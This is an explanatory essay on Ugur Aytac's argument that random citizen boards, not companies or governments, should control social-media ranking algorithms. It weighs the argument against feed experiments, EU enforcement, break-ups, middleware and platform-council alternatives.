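# Ugur Aytac's "Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control": the argument, the proposed citizen boards and the objections

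## The article and its test for a democratic public sphere

In *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, a 2024 article in the *Journal of Politics* (volume 86, issue 4, pages 1431–1445), the political philosopher Ugur Aytac argues that a few technology companies hold a power over public debate that no democracy should leave in their hands. Facebook, YouTube, Twitter (now X) and Google use automated systems to decide which posts, videos and search results each person sees and in what order. Whoever sets those systems has a large say in what a society notices and argues about. Aytac proposes giving this control to ordinary citizens, picked at random, who would sit on boards inside the companies and make binding decisions. He does not want governments to have it because they have their own reasons to steer public debate.

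Uğur Aytaç has a doctorate in political theory from the University of Amsterdam and has been an assistant professor at Utrecht University since 2023, working on power, legitimacy and democracy. Aytaç holds that theorists who ask whether power is legitimate should look beyond the state to structures such as patriarchy and capitalism, because these shape the conditions in which states act. This view extends easily to treating a company's software as a political institution.

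In political theory, a public sphere is the set of processes through which a population forms its opinions on common affairs. Aytac includes informal processes as well as formal ones, and counts rhetoric, protest, social mobilization and agenda-setting (the struggle over which issues get attention) alongside reasoned debate. The digital public sphere is the part that social media, search engines and similar services carry. Nobody can look through every video on YouTube, so a recommendation system picks a few and puts one of them first. A search engine does the same with web pages. The article calls these systems ranking algorithms. "Algorithmic power" is a company's automated capacity to shape who becomes visible, how information spreads and what users experience.

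Aytac's remedy is a Citizen Board of Governance for each large platform. Its members would be chosen by sortition, the random selection that many courts use for juries. Each board would be a mini-public, a group of citizens chosen this way who learn about an issue, deliberate, and then advise on it or decide it. Aytac's boards would have the power to decide.

The article leaves out many common complaints about these companies, including how they handle users' data and other aspects of their site design, because the proposed board would deal only with ranking. Supporters of sortition usually want each body to handle a single issue, since several at once would soon overwhelm people without specialist training, and Aytac accepts this limit. Ranking is a test case, and if it went well, a network of boards might follow, each responsible for a different function of the digital public sphere. The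 choice of ranking is therefore not a claim about where the companies' power is greatest. A board could also find it hard to deal with ranking alone, since personalized ranking depends on data about users.

### The no-elite-control standard

Aytac's whole argument depends on the premise that no "group of political, social, and/or economic elites" should control "the functioning of the public sphere". He calls this a desideratum, meaning something one wants to see satisfied. This report calls it "the no-elite-control standard".

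A group has control in this sense if it is in a position to skew the formation of opinion heavily toward its own values or interests, even if it doesn't dictate what anyone thinks. It might make some issues invisible, deprive other groups of the resources they need to take part, or set the terms on which they may use those resources. Having this power is enough, so a company that could bury a topic fails the test even if it never does so.

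Aytac also states the point positively, saying that the capacity to influence public opinion should be fairly dispersed among citizens. The article treats the two versions as equivalent, but a society could meet the negative one without meeting the positive one. Suppose a thousand rich people with no common aims each had a hundred times the reach of an ordinary voter. No group would have control, but hardly anyone would call the dispersal fair. The negative version is less demanding, so theorists of different schools are more likely to accept it, and it is enough to support most of the case against the companies.

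Aytac argues that three otherwise differing traditions in democratic theory can accept the standard. Deliberative democrats tie the authority of laws to public reasoning among equals. Jürgen Habermas wants the channels through which opinion forms to "be kept free from the pressure of political and other functional elites", and Thomas Christiano wants public deliberation to have an egalitarian structure, so that ordinary citizens' interests get due consideration. Concentrated power over the main venues of debate would defeat both aims.

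Republicans in political philosophy, as opposed to the American party, care first about freedom from domination. Philip Pettit, their leading theorist, thinks elections alone cannot keep a government under popular control. Citizens also have to watch it, object and organize resistance, and they need ways to do so that nobody can take away. An elite that captured the public sphere could take them away.

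Realists start from how power works in actual politics. Samuel Bagg values democratic institutions because they make it harder for elites to entrench themselves, and Steven Klein values them because they can "organize the collective power of the generally disorganized majority". Control over political communication helps an elite win other kinds of power, so realists have reason to deny that control to any elite.

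Agreement on the standard deserves a little suspicion, because people who could all accept it want quite different institutions. Bagg, in *The Power of the Multitude* (2018), uses the worry about elite capture to defend competitive elections, universal suffrage and a state with substantial discretion, though a later article by Bagg, on which Aytac also draws, defends sortition as a safeguard against corruption. Stahl, in *Taking the Public Sphere Seriously*, starts from Habermas and agrees that private companies should not control the main digital venues, but favours institutions modelled on European public broadcasters, independent of the state, open to citizens' challenges and subject to constitutional requirements.

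Further claims narrow the range of possible replacements. One is part of the standard itself, which lists political elites beside economic ones, so a government that ran the ranking algorithms could fail it as surely as Facebook does. A republican might object that, on Pettit's view, a state that citizens really control does not dominate them, so whether elected politicians are an elite in the relevant sense depends on how well the democracy works. Aytac therefore needs the empirical claim that politicians would use the algorithms for their own ends. The argument also requires that breaking up the platforms would harm the public sphere too much, and that organized interests find it hard to capture a body whose members are chosen by lot. Any of these claims could be false even if the standard is correct. The standard therefore gives a strong reason against the present arrangement but a much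 weaker one for any particular replacement.

Patberg (2025), in *What is Social Media's Place in Democracy?*, has a related worry that the whole literature on reforming social media proposes reforms before settling what social media are for. They can inform people, host deliberation, help activists, or support voting and representation, and a platform built for one of these purposes may serve another badly. Patberg thinks they should chiefly strengthen people on the periphery of politics against the institutions at its centre, and would design reforms with that purpose in mind. The no-elite-control standard does not specify a purpose. Aytac could reply that it should not, since a platform's purpose is itself a political question, which a board of citizens is better placed to settle than philosophers are. That seems right to a point, but it means that the standard cannot be used to judge whether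 a board has chosen well.

### The earlier argument: digital domination

Of the three traditions, the republican one has the longest history in Aytac's work on platforms. *Digital Domination* (Aytac 2022), published in *Political Studies* online in 2022 and in print in 2024, criticizes social media companies in Pettit's terms. For Pettit, one party dominates another by having "the capacity to interfere on an arbitrary basis in certain choices" that the other can make. Interference restricts someone's options, and it is arbitrary when the person subject to it does not control the power behind it. Because the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, a kind master who never gives an order still dominates the slave.

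Pettit classifies domination by who holds the power. Domination is public when the state holds power over citizens, and it puts the state's legitimacy at stake. Domination of one private party by another, as in a family or a workplace, is private, and the state ought to protect the weaker party as a matter of social justice. Under this scheme, Facebook could only be a private dominator. Aytac instead classifies domination by which choices the power threatens and in what role people make them. A husband who controls his wife's domestic labour and social life dominates her within the family. If he can also curb her political rights, he dominates her as a citizen too, though he is still a private person. Aytac calls a private actor's domination of people in their role as citizens "quasi-public domination".

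A quasi-public dominator differs from a firm with ordinary corporate influence because it has direct power of its own. A firm that lobbies a legislature is like a man who persuades a slave's master to treat the slave badly, while a quasi-public dominator is like a second master. Aytac thinks having a second master is worse, other things equal, because domination then has more points of entry and is harder to fight.

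The label matters in republican theory because republicans consider public domination more urgent than private domination. A state that escapes its citizens' control will not reliably protect them from one another. If platforms can suppress the argument and protest that citizens use to keep the state in check, they belong among the urgent cases. Leaving the problem to the state also becomes a less obvious solution, because platforms affect how the state itself works.

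Aytac describes two ways the companies come to dominate citizens. One is content moderation, the removal of posts and the suspension of accounts. Company rules forbid hate speech, for example, but outside the extreme cases people disagree about what hate speech is, so moderators have a lot of discretion. In 2020 Twitter suspended the account of Lawyers for Civil Rights, a Boston nonprofit, after it posted support for Black Lives Matter. For Aytac, the problem is that citizens have no control over such decisions, even when the moderators judge correctly. Citizens also cannot easily leave, because public attention is concentrated on a few platforms. Even Facebook's Oversight Board, which can reverse the company's content decisions, exists only through the goodwill of the company's executives.

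The other route to domination is ranking, which is harder to see because the company takes nothing down. Citizens choose whether to exchange reasons with people they disagree with, fight them, or do some of both, and they may sensibly vary this by topic. Someone might refuse to treat racism as a reasonable position, for example, and still want a careful discussion of euthanasia. Algorithms that maximize engagement favour outrage and group loyalty, which makes deliberation slower and more taxing. This happens in a loop, because a user's past clicks determine what is easy to find next. The complaint does not depend on a preference for deliberation, since Aytac adds that an algorithm that made it very hard to interact with like-minded people would also count as domination.

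The half of the argument about ranking depends more on evidence than the half about moderation. A company that can suspend an account plainly has the capacity to interfere. But if its algorithms barely change how people argue, its capacity to interfere through ranking is small, however little control citizens have over it. Aytac acknowledges that studies of echo chambers disagree, and concedes that if the sceptics are right, the claim about ranking holds only for users who do end up in like-minded company.

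One natural objection is that social media gave people more options than they had before, when most citizens had no way to address a large public. Aytac answers with Pettit's case of the debtor and the creditor. A loan gives the borrower more options, but it also gives the lender power over the borrower, including over the options the loan created. A person can therefore gain from a relationship and still be dominated within it. This reply works against the view that a net gain in options rules out domination, but it leaves open how bad the domination is. A citizen could reasonably prefer a large audience that a platform can take away to a small but secure one.

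Private owners had power over public debate long before Facebook. Aytac grants that newspapers and broadcasters can damage citizens' equality of influence, but holds that they mainly dominate their own journalists, whereas platforms directly regulate what large numbers of citizens say. Platforms also benefit from network effects (a service becomes more valuable to each user as others join), which push the industry toward monopoly. Small interferences with speech also add up. When Facebook removed photographs of breastfeeding as nudity, each removal may have been a minor annoyance, but thousands of them lent support to patriarchal norms about women's bodies.

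### The radical republican criticism

Pettit's account requires a dominator, a person or organized group with the power to interfere. Radical republicans think his account therefore misses domination by structures such as markets and social hierarchies. Alex Gourevitch gives the example of labour. If one group owns all the productive assets, everyone else must work for some owner, even if they are free to leave a particular one. Hoeksema (2023), in *Digital Domination and the Promise of Radical Republicanism*, applies this point to platforms. Platforms owe their position to network effects, to investors willing to wait for profits while a firm grows, and to control of data and infrastructure that governments have come to need. Many European governments, for instance, relied on Google and Apple for COVID-19 contact-tracing apps. Hoeksema adds a subtler influence that the political theorist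 Michael Thompson calls constitutive domination, in which a powerful group shapes norms and habits in its own interest until people take the arrangement for granted.

Aytac had already explained the choice to stay with Pettit in *Digital Domination*. The powers of social media companies, Aytac wrote, are "rather centralized and under the intentional control of corporate bodies", so an identifiable agent holds them, and the article did not need a more complicated model. Hoeksema does not deny that such agents exist, and offers the structural account as a supplement, though one that should take priority. Aytac's choice seems reasonable for diagnosis, since people at YouTube do decide what its recommendation system aims at. It is less suitable as a guide to remedies, because a company funded by advertising needs its users' attention whoever governs its algorithms. Hoeksema therefore wants reform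 to extend to the economics and the infrastructure, with utility-style regulation and a communally owned digital commons.

Stahl raises a different objection, that if domination primarily affects individual users, then harm to the public as a whole, including citizens who never use social media, becomes secondary. *Digital Domination* is somewhat open to this objection. In a note on who should exercise democratic control, Aytac leans toward a platform's users rather than the entire citizenry, arguing that anyone else who wants a say can sign up.

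In the 2024 article, Aytac takes the opposite view, that control over ranking should not belong to users alone, because all citizens have comparable interests in the democratic quality of the public sphere. Aytac's complaint is also now about the concentration of power rather than the domination of individuals. Concentrated power lets companies settle what political equality means online, gives them leverage over journalism and denies citizens a tool against other elites. Readers can find that troubling without accepting Pettit's theory of freedom. Content moderation, which was half of the earlier case, gets less attention than ranking. *Digital Domination* expressed a preference for "collective but pluralist routes to democratic control" and left the details to future research, whereas the later article proposes an institution.

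## Why company control of ranking algorithms is said to be undemocratic

Aytac starts the case against the companies by explicitly assuming that a few platforms carry a significant part of public debate, though they need not be its only venues. When Aytac wrote, only five platforms had more than 1% of the market, and political movements needed to be visible on them to recruit people and raise resources. Aytac then makes three charges against the companies, about visibility, journalism and public attention.

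### Who decides what counts as equal visibility

A ranking algorithm makes some people's posts more visible than others', so one might want it to treat everyone equally, but people disagree about what equal treatment would be. Their answers can differ widely. Suppose, in an example that is not Aytac's, that a platform has 1,000 users, of whom 800 hold view A and 200 hold view B, and each writes one post on the subject.

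| Ranking rule | Visibility of A | Visibility of B | What the rule treats equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror users' preferences | 80% | 20% | Each user |
| Give each view an equal hearing | 50% | 50% | Each view |
| Show only reasoned posts, if 10% of A's posts and 30% of B's qualify | 57% | 43% | Each reasoned post |
| Show only reasoned posts, if 30% of A's posts and 10% of B's qualify | 92% | 8% | Each reasoned post |

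Each rule can reasonably be defended. Mirroring gives users an accurate picture of what others think, but it favours the status quo. A minority has to be seen before it can win anyone over, and a democracy is supposed to give minorities a chance to become majorities. An equal hearing provides that chance, but it makes B look more popular than it is and gives each B supporter four times the visibility of each A supporter. The rule about reasoned posts applies the same test to everyone, which some people think is all equality requires. But whether a public sphere should favour argument over, say, emotional appeal is itself a political question, and one side may find that test easier to pass.

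Aytac concludes that political equality is an "essentially contested concept", the philosopher W. B. Gallie's term for an idea whose proper use people can never finally settle. The dispute is therefore about who decides what political equality requires of ranking algorithms. At present a few company executives decide, and their decision works rather like a rule of political competition, because parties and campaigns change what they post to be seen.

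A company would still face the charge if it showed the newest posts first, because that favours whoever posts most often. Executives are probably thinking about engagement rather than political equality, but that does not answer the charge. Their rule still distributes visibility, and it is not reassuring if nobody considered whether the distribution was fair.

A harder objection is that newspaper editors also decide whose views to print, and few people want a citizens' board at every newspaper. Aytac has to reply that control over platforms is more concentrated, since it is easier to change newspapers than to leave a dominant platform. So the argument that company control is undemocratic cannot rest only on every ranking rule being contestable. It also needs the premise that very few companies choose the rules for very many people.

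### News outlets and the algorithms

Journalists also adapt to ranking algorithms. Many outlets depend on online advertising, which pays only if people see their stories, so editors consider what they think the algorithms will favour. Aytac cites research finding that these beliefs influence which stories outlets cover, how they frame them and what they emphasize. When platforms favour video over text, outlets also have to spend more on production, which can leave less money for covering other subjects. Non-profit outlets face similar pressure unless foundations provide most of their funding. Aytac is careful not to exaggerate this influence, noting that journalists often say their professional principles still play an important part in editorial decisions.

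The main examples are dated. In 2016 Facebook changed its algorithm to put posts from friends and family ahead of posts from publishers, and outlets' visibility fell substantially. In 2017 Facebook and Google supplied about 70% of news websites' external traffic, meaning visits that came through other sites rather than directly. That figure is too old to show much about how dependent outlets are today.

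More recent evidence comes from X, where users in 2023 could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, collected the first 100 posts that several hundred American users would have seen in each. News organizations wrote about 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the algorithmic one. Posts by political activists were about 27% more common in the algorithmic feed, and entertainment posts were more common too. This is evidence that a platform can push news aside, but not that newsrooms still write with X in mind. An outlet that gets few readers from a platform has less reason to please it, so a company that becomes more able to hide the news could become less able to shape how journalists write it.

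One might object that this is ordinary market pressure, which commercial news has always faced. Aytac accepts that the pressure is not new but sees a difference in who applies it. In a conventional news market it comes from the separate choices of millions of consumers, whereas a single platform can set the terms on which outlets compete. This distinction is only partly convincing, because an algorithm built to hold people's attention reflects much of what consumers want. The Facebook change of 2016 is Aytac's best example, since an outlet could lose much of its audience that way even if its readers' tastes stayed the same.

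### Issues that stay off the agenda

Political scientists distinguish between winning a dispute and preventing one. A factory owner who persuades a town council to vote down a pollution rule uses power in its most familiar form. If the owner is so influential that nobody ever proposes the rule, people have no chance to contest the issue. In 1962, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described this kind of influence as a second face of power.

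Aytac applies this idea to attention, meaning how the public divides its focus among issues, rather than to the visibility of particular people or groups. Making a group less visible interferes with its efforts to advance its interests. Diverting attention from an issue is a more fundamental interference, because people may then never realize that they have a stake in it. Aytac thinks political and economic elites already narrow public debate in this way and that the companies add another layer of elite influence. One sign that the problem may have got worse is that wealthy and high-status people appear in news coverage less often online than in conventional media.

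More important for Aytac, company control prevents citizens from using the same technology for their own purposes. An algorithm under popular control might draw attention to political corruption, for example, or to policies that benefit the wealthy and rarely make the news.

Unlike the rest of the argument, this complaint is about a lost opportunity rather than a harm. A society without ranking algorithms would also lack this means of weakening its elites, but nobody would say for that reason that an elite controlled its public sphere. So the complaint doesn't follow from the no-elite-control standard alone. It also depends on the claim that a democracy should use available means of weakening its elites, and on the prediction that citizens would use this one well. Aytac is cautious about the prediction, saying only that citizens would have an interest in such algorithms, not that they would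 certainly choose them.

### What experiments on feeds have found

The best evidence on visibility comes from Twitter. When it introduced personalized ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on a reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021) compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with users who had the personalized feed. The researchers, several of whom worked at Twitter, tracked posts from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. They measured amplification, the extra reach that posts had in the personalized feed. An amplification of 100% means double the reach.

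In six of the seven countries, the main party of the right gained more than the main party of the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Conservatives gained 167% and the Liberals 43%. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. Contrary to a common belief, far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones. The figures probably understate the effect of ranking, because people with chronological feeds still saw posts shared by people with personalized ones.

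When Huszár and colleagues looked at politicians individually, however, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can hold because politicians' audiences overlap, and a party whose members all reach the same readers gains less combined reach than one whose members reach different readers. This supports Aytac's point about equality, because anyone who asks whether Twitter treated left and right equally must first decide whether equality between politicians or between parties matters.

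The largest experiments on whether changing people's feeds changes their beliefs found very little effect. Around the 2020 US election, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics to alter the feeds of consenting users for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved some of them to a chronological feed. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, polarization over issues or affective polarization, which is hostility toward the other party.

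Two companion experiments had similar results. One removed reshared posts from the feed. In the other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues cut exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third for some of the 23,377 Facebook users they studied. This had no measurable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes. The project's leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, did not know why. In UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023), they suggested that three months might be too short, that the platforms had already been around for years, or that people have other sources of information.

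Another problem with the comparison is that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's normal algorithm during the experiment, many of them intended to limit misinformation after the election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in this period, so the normal feed may have looked better than it usually was. This weakens the finding about misinformation more than the finding about attitudes. The changes also support Aytac's argument, whatever their effect on attitudes, because one company repeatedly changed what a country saw of a disputed election, and the public still doesn't know exactly when most of the changes took effect or what each one did.

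Later experiments on X did find political effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran one without the company's help, described in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a version of which appeared in *Science* in 2025. They recruited 1,256 American users in the summer of 2024 and gave them a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. The feeds were left unchanged for three days. For the next week, the extension moved such posts down for some users and added more of them for others.

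Users who saw fewer of these posts became warmer toward the opposing party by 2.11 points on a 100-point scale, and users who saw more became colder by 2.48 points. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals that run from nearly zero to more than four points. The experiment tested a ranking rule that the researchers designed, so it doesn't measure the effect of X's own algorithm. But it indicates what someone in control of the algorithm could do, and Aytac's standard concerns that capacity. Changing the ranking also had no significant effect on how much people used X, so a company might be able to do it without losing much user activity.

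Gauthier and colleagues tested X's actual algorithm by randomly assigning 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among those who had used the chronological feed before the study, switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. The effect was 0.11 standard deviations on policy priorities, 0.08 on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and 0.12 on the war in Ukraine. A shift of 0.12 would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. Party identification and affective polarization did not change.

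Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. People who tried the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, and people who leave such a feed keep following the accounts they found there. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off would therefore miss the influence it has already had, which may explain both this result and those at Meta. This explanation is plausible but uncertain. Only about 1,200 participants started with the chronological feed, and they had chosen it themselves, so they may have differed from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

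### How much small effects matter

Aytac writes that the legitimacy problem is "not necessarily tied to any specific empirical pattern". This is right as far as the direction of bias goes. If Twitter's algorithm had favoured the left, or neither side, its executives would still have made the decision, and people who had no say in it could object even if they liked the result.

Although Aytac's argument does not require evidence that rankings are biased, it does require evidence that they have influence, because a company whose ranking made hardly any difference would not fail the no-elite-control standard.

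That influence need not show up in surveys of attitudes. Aytac counts agenda-setting and mobilization as part of the public sphere, and the measured effects on what people see are large. The experiments also changed the feeds of only a limited number of users. News outlets and campaigns wouldn't adapt to a study of 5,000 people, but they would respond if a platform changed everyone's feed. These experiments can't measure such responses, which might make the total effect larger or smaller.

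Small effects on opinion would still weaken the case for a costly reform. If ranking hardly changes what people think, replacing a bad algorithm with a better one would make little difference to their opinions. This would most weaken Aytac's hope of using algorithms against entrenched elites, which depends on what a change of control could achieve. The objection about who decides would still stand, but people can reasonably ask how much to spend on correcting an illegitimate power that has little effect.

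It is debatable whether the effects on X are small in that sense. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, said that they are small by statistical convention but appeared after only seven weeks, whereas people have used such feeds for years. The algorithm raised the share of users who thought the Trump investigations unacceptable from about 20% to 25%. A shift of that size in votes would decide many elections, though nobody has shown that these opinions carry over into votes. The evidence is good enough to treat control of ranking as a political power, but it doesn't settle whether that power is great enough to justify rebuilding the companies' governance.

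### Chatbots and AI search answers

Aytac's article does not extend the argument to AI assistants, but Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, counts ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with social media and search engines, among the "algorithmic intermediaries" through which people now deal with one another. Some of Aytac's premises would still apply. A company that puts an AI answer at the top of a search page still chooses which sources and issues people notice, and news outlets that rely on search would still depend on its choices. The 80/20 example also applies to the share of an answer that a chatbot gives each competing view. But a chatbot mostly composes its own text for one person and does not rank what citizens say to one another, so the complaint about unequal visibility among speakers would need a new argument, probably one about persuasion. The claim that users cannot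 easily leave would also need a new argument, because someone who changes chatbots doesn't lose an audience. The experiments on feeds cannot support either claim about chatbots, since they measured the effects of reordering other people's posts.

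## Other remedies: regulation, break-ups, user choice and shared ownership

Someone who agrees that a few companies have too much power over ranking might still prefer another remedy to a citizens' board at each company. Governments could regulate the companies more strictly or break them up, users could choose their own algorithms, or the public could own the platforms. Aytac finds each option either undesirable or incomplete.

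### Regulation by elected governments

Elected governments have a mandate from voters, who can remove them, and they have the power to investigate and fine. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, raises five objections to giving the public a more direct part in governing AI. Two apply readily to ranking: participation takes a lot of resources, and it duplicates institutions that democracies already have. On this view, it would be better to leave the task to parliaments, regulators and courts than to build new bodies. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply to eight sceptical arguments about democratizing AI that they consider plausible at first glance but mistaken.

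Aytac answers the charge of duplication by arguing that governments have a conflict of interest. Citizens judge politicians in the public sphere, so politicians who control it can influence how they are judged. Politicians also worry about the next election and listen to corporate lobbyists. Aytac finds it barely conceivable that state regulation would make neglected stories about political corruption more visible.

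This is a good objection to letting a government decide what ranks first, but it is much weaker against a rule that only requires companies to offer users a choice, because a minister can't use such a rule to bury a scandal. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) mostly takes this more limited approach. The largest platforms must assess the risks that their recommendation systems create, take effective measures against them, and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user.

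In 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these rules on the largest platforms, used them mainly to protect users' health. In February it objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and personalized recommendations. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and could face a fine of up to 6% of the worldwide turnover of its parent company, ByteDance, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. That would be about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025. In July the Commission issued findings against Facebook and Instagram that also covered personalized recommendations, MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reported. In November it turned to "rabbit holes", in which TikTok keeps showing videos about sadness or body image to people who have watched a few. The European Commission's *Commission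 preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* stresses the danger to minors and vulnerable adults.

All these findings are preliminary, and none concerns how much visibility each political view should get. That should reassure anyone who fears political control, but it doesn't resolve Aytac's complaint. The DSA also covers risks to elections and civic debate. If officials enforce that part more vigorously, they will do more to solve the problem Aytac raises, but Aytac's objection to them will also become stronger.

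*Digital Domination* raises the different objection that regulation leaves companies too much discretion. Companies decide what vague rules mean, and Aytac expects them to do too much when precise rules punish them for doing too little. Companies also change their technology faster than legislatures can change the law.

The DSA's record supports this objection. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined TikTok's own risk assessment. TikTok uses "dispersion" models to avoid recommending a series of similar videos, but doesn't state in its report how much repetition it tolerates. It justifies rating the remaining risk as medium by citing the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules. But the dispersion models deal with videos that break no rule, so the number of removals doesn't measure whether they work. Companies that assess their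 own risks can also choose which ones to look for. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X's three annual risk reports never assessed Grok, the chatbot built into the platform.

Enforcement does have some effect. The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 and accepted X's proposed remedies the following July, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026), although the case concerned matters such as paid verification badges rather than ranking. Vergnolle also describes intense pressure from the US administration to scale back enforcement. Citizens' boards would share this weakness, since the administration could put the same pressure on any country that imposed a board on an American company.

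A clearer case of political influence over an algorithm comes from the United States. In 2024 Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or leave the country, partly because members feared that China could steer what Americans saw. President Trump approved a deal in September 2025. In January 2026 a mostly American-owned joint venture took over, with the task of retraining the algorithm on American users' data. The software company Oracle is among its main investors. The government had a say in who would own the algorithm, and owners who need its goodwill have a reason to please it even if it never gives an order. The transfer alone does not show that anyone has biased the ranking, but Aytac's no-elite-control standard is about the capacity for control, whether or not anyone uses it, so it counts against this arrangement. It counts much less against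 a fine for addictive design, which gives officials no say over who owns the company.

### Breaking up the companies

Break-ups address concentration directly, and they don't require anyone to decide what the public should see. The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whose view Aytac (2025) discusses in *What is the Point of Social Media?*, wants competition law to produce smaller companies, stop large ones from buying start-ups early, and separate functions such as communication and the trade in data. He also thinks democracy benefits from having several online communities with different rules about speech.

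Aytac has two objections to break-ups. A social network is valuable to public debate because so many people are on it, so splitting it up would destroy much of that value. Companies would also still control the algorithms, so citizens still couldn't use them to draw attention to what elites would rather hide.

The first objection doesn't apply to every kind of break-up. If Meta had to sell Instagram, both networks could keep their users. Separating a platform from its advertising business would not divide its audience either. Even several small networks could share an audience if the law made them exchange posts, just as people with different email providers can write to each other. The second objection is better, since ten companies that all sell advertising would probably all rank posts for engagement. But ten real competitors might well satisfy the no-elite-control standard. They could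 not provide the popular control that Aytac also wants, so this objection relies on the more speculative part of the argument.

Break-ups are also hard to win in court. In November 2025 a US federal judge rejected the government's attempt to make Meta give up Instagram and WhatsApp, finding that Meta did not hold a monopoly because it now competed with TikTok and YouTube. Critics of regulation similarly note that the leading social networks have changed repeatedly over three decades. Aytac replies that a temporary monopoly can still control public opinion while it lasts. That seems right, because a company that dominates for ten years will hold that position through several elections.

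### Letting users choose their algorithms

Another option is to keep the network whole and let each user choose who ranks the content they see. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and other advocates call the outside services that would do the ranking "middleware". A newspaper, a church or a trade union could offer a ranking, and users could switch between rankings without losing their contacts. The advantage over a citizens' board is that nobody has to choose one answer for everybody, which may be better if people will never agree on what political equality requires.

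Aytac accepts that a market in algorithms could disperse power but fears that it would fragment the public sphere. Citizens need some shared awareness of public affairs to argue about them or to organize. However, a company's personalized feed already differs from one user to the next. If a few popular services each showed millions of subscribers much the same posts, people might share more awareness of public affairs than they do now.

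Bluesky, a social network that grew as people left X, many because they disliked its owner, shows that the technology works. Anyone can build a feed there, and users can follow several while staying on the same network. The political divide between Bluesky and X probably fragments debate more than the choice of feeds within Bluesky does. Middleware can sometimes work without a platform's help. The browser extension that Piccardi and colleagues used to reorder X feeds was a small example. Such an extension can't reorder the feed in a phone app, though, and someone has to pay for the language model that reads the posts.

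A more serious problem is that many people never choose, so whoever sets the default would keep much of the power. Only about a quarter of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had picked the chronological feed. Aytac also points out that a company that offers a few options still controls what they are.

A Dutch case shows how a company can weaken even a simple choice. Facebook and Instagram had a feed without profiling, as the DSA requires, but it was hard to find and did not stay switched on. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court issued a preliminary injunction ordering changes. Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* quotes the court's view that a choice that does not persist defeats the law's aim of "genuine autonomy". Dutch users have been able to switch permanently since 1 January 2026. Meta appealed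 but dropped its substantive objections one working day before the hearing, according to Bits of Freedom (2026). The appeals court upheld the ruling in March 2026, as reported in Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026).

Meta had a reason not to make the choice easy, since Guess and colleagues had found that people with chronological feeds spent much less time on its platforms. The ruling gives users a real way to avoid profiling, but Meta still designs both feeds.

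### Shared ownership and councils

None of these remedies changes the companies' goals. James Muldoon's platform socialism would try to change them through social ownership of digital assets, workplace democracy, and governance by everyone a platform affects. The best argument for it, which builds on Hoeksema's point about advertising, is that a socially owned platform could pursue something other than its users' attention.

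Aytac is sympathetic to Muldoon's proposal but distrusts its use of elections. Winning an election takes money and organization, which tend to exclude ordinary people, and the risk of elite capture matters more where citizens need a channel for challenging elites. The 2025 article adds that stakeholders have interests of their own. Employees might prefer an entertaining platform to one that facilitates public debate, because the entertaining one would make more money. If consumers also want entertainment, the groups won't check one another, and Aytac sees no reason to expect their bargaining to serve democracy.

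In the version of Social Media Councils proposed by Article 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, representatives of civil society and other stakeholders would oversee content moderation. Platforms would comply voluntarily, which makes the councils easier to set up than Aytac's citizen boards but also lets companies ignore them. Aytac wants ordinary citizens to make binding decisions, and admits that this is more utopian but claims that it would better resist corporate interests.

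*Platform Democracy Now!* (Gowder 2023) expands the idea into three layers of councils. Local councils of perhaps 50 users and nonusers, chosen by lottery, would hear appeals about moderation and propose local changes to the rules. They would choose the members of regional councils, which would choose the members of a global council. Companies would have to give public reasons for rejecting a proposal, and the regional councils could block a major change in the rules for users if perhaps 80% of them objected.

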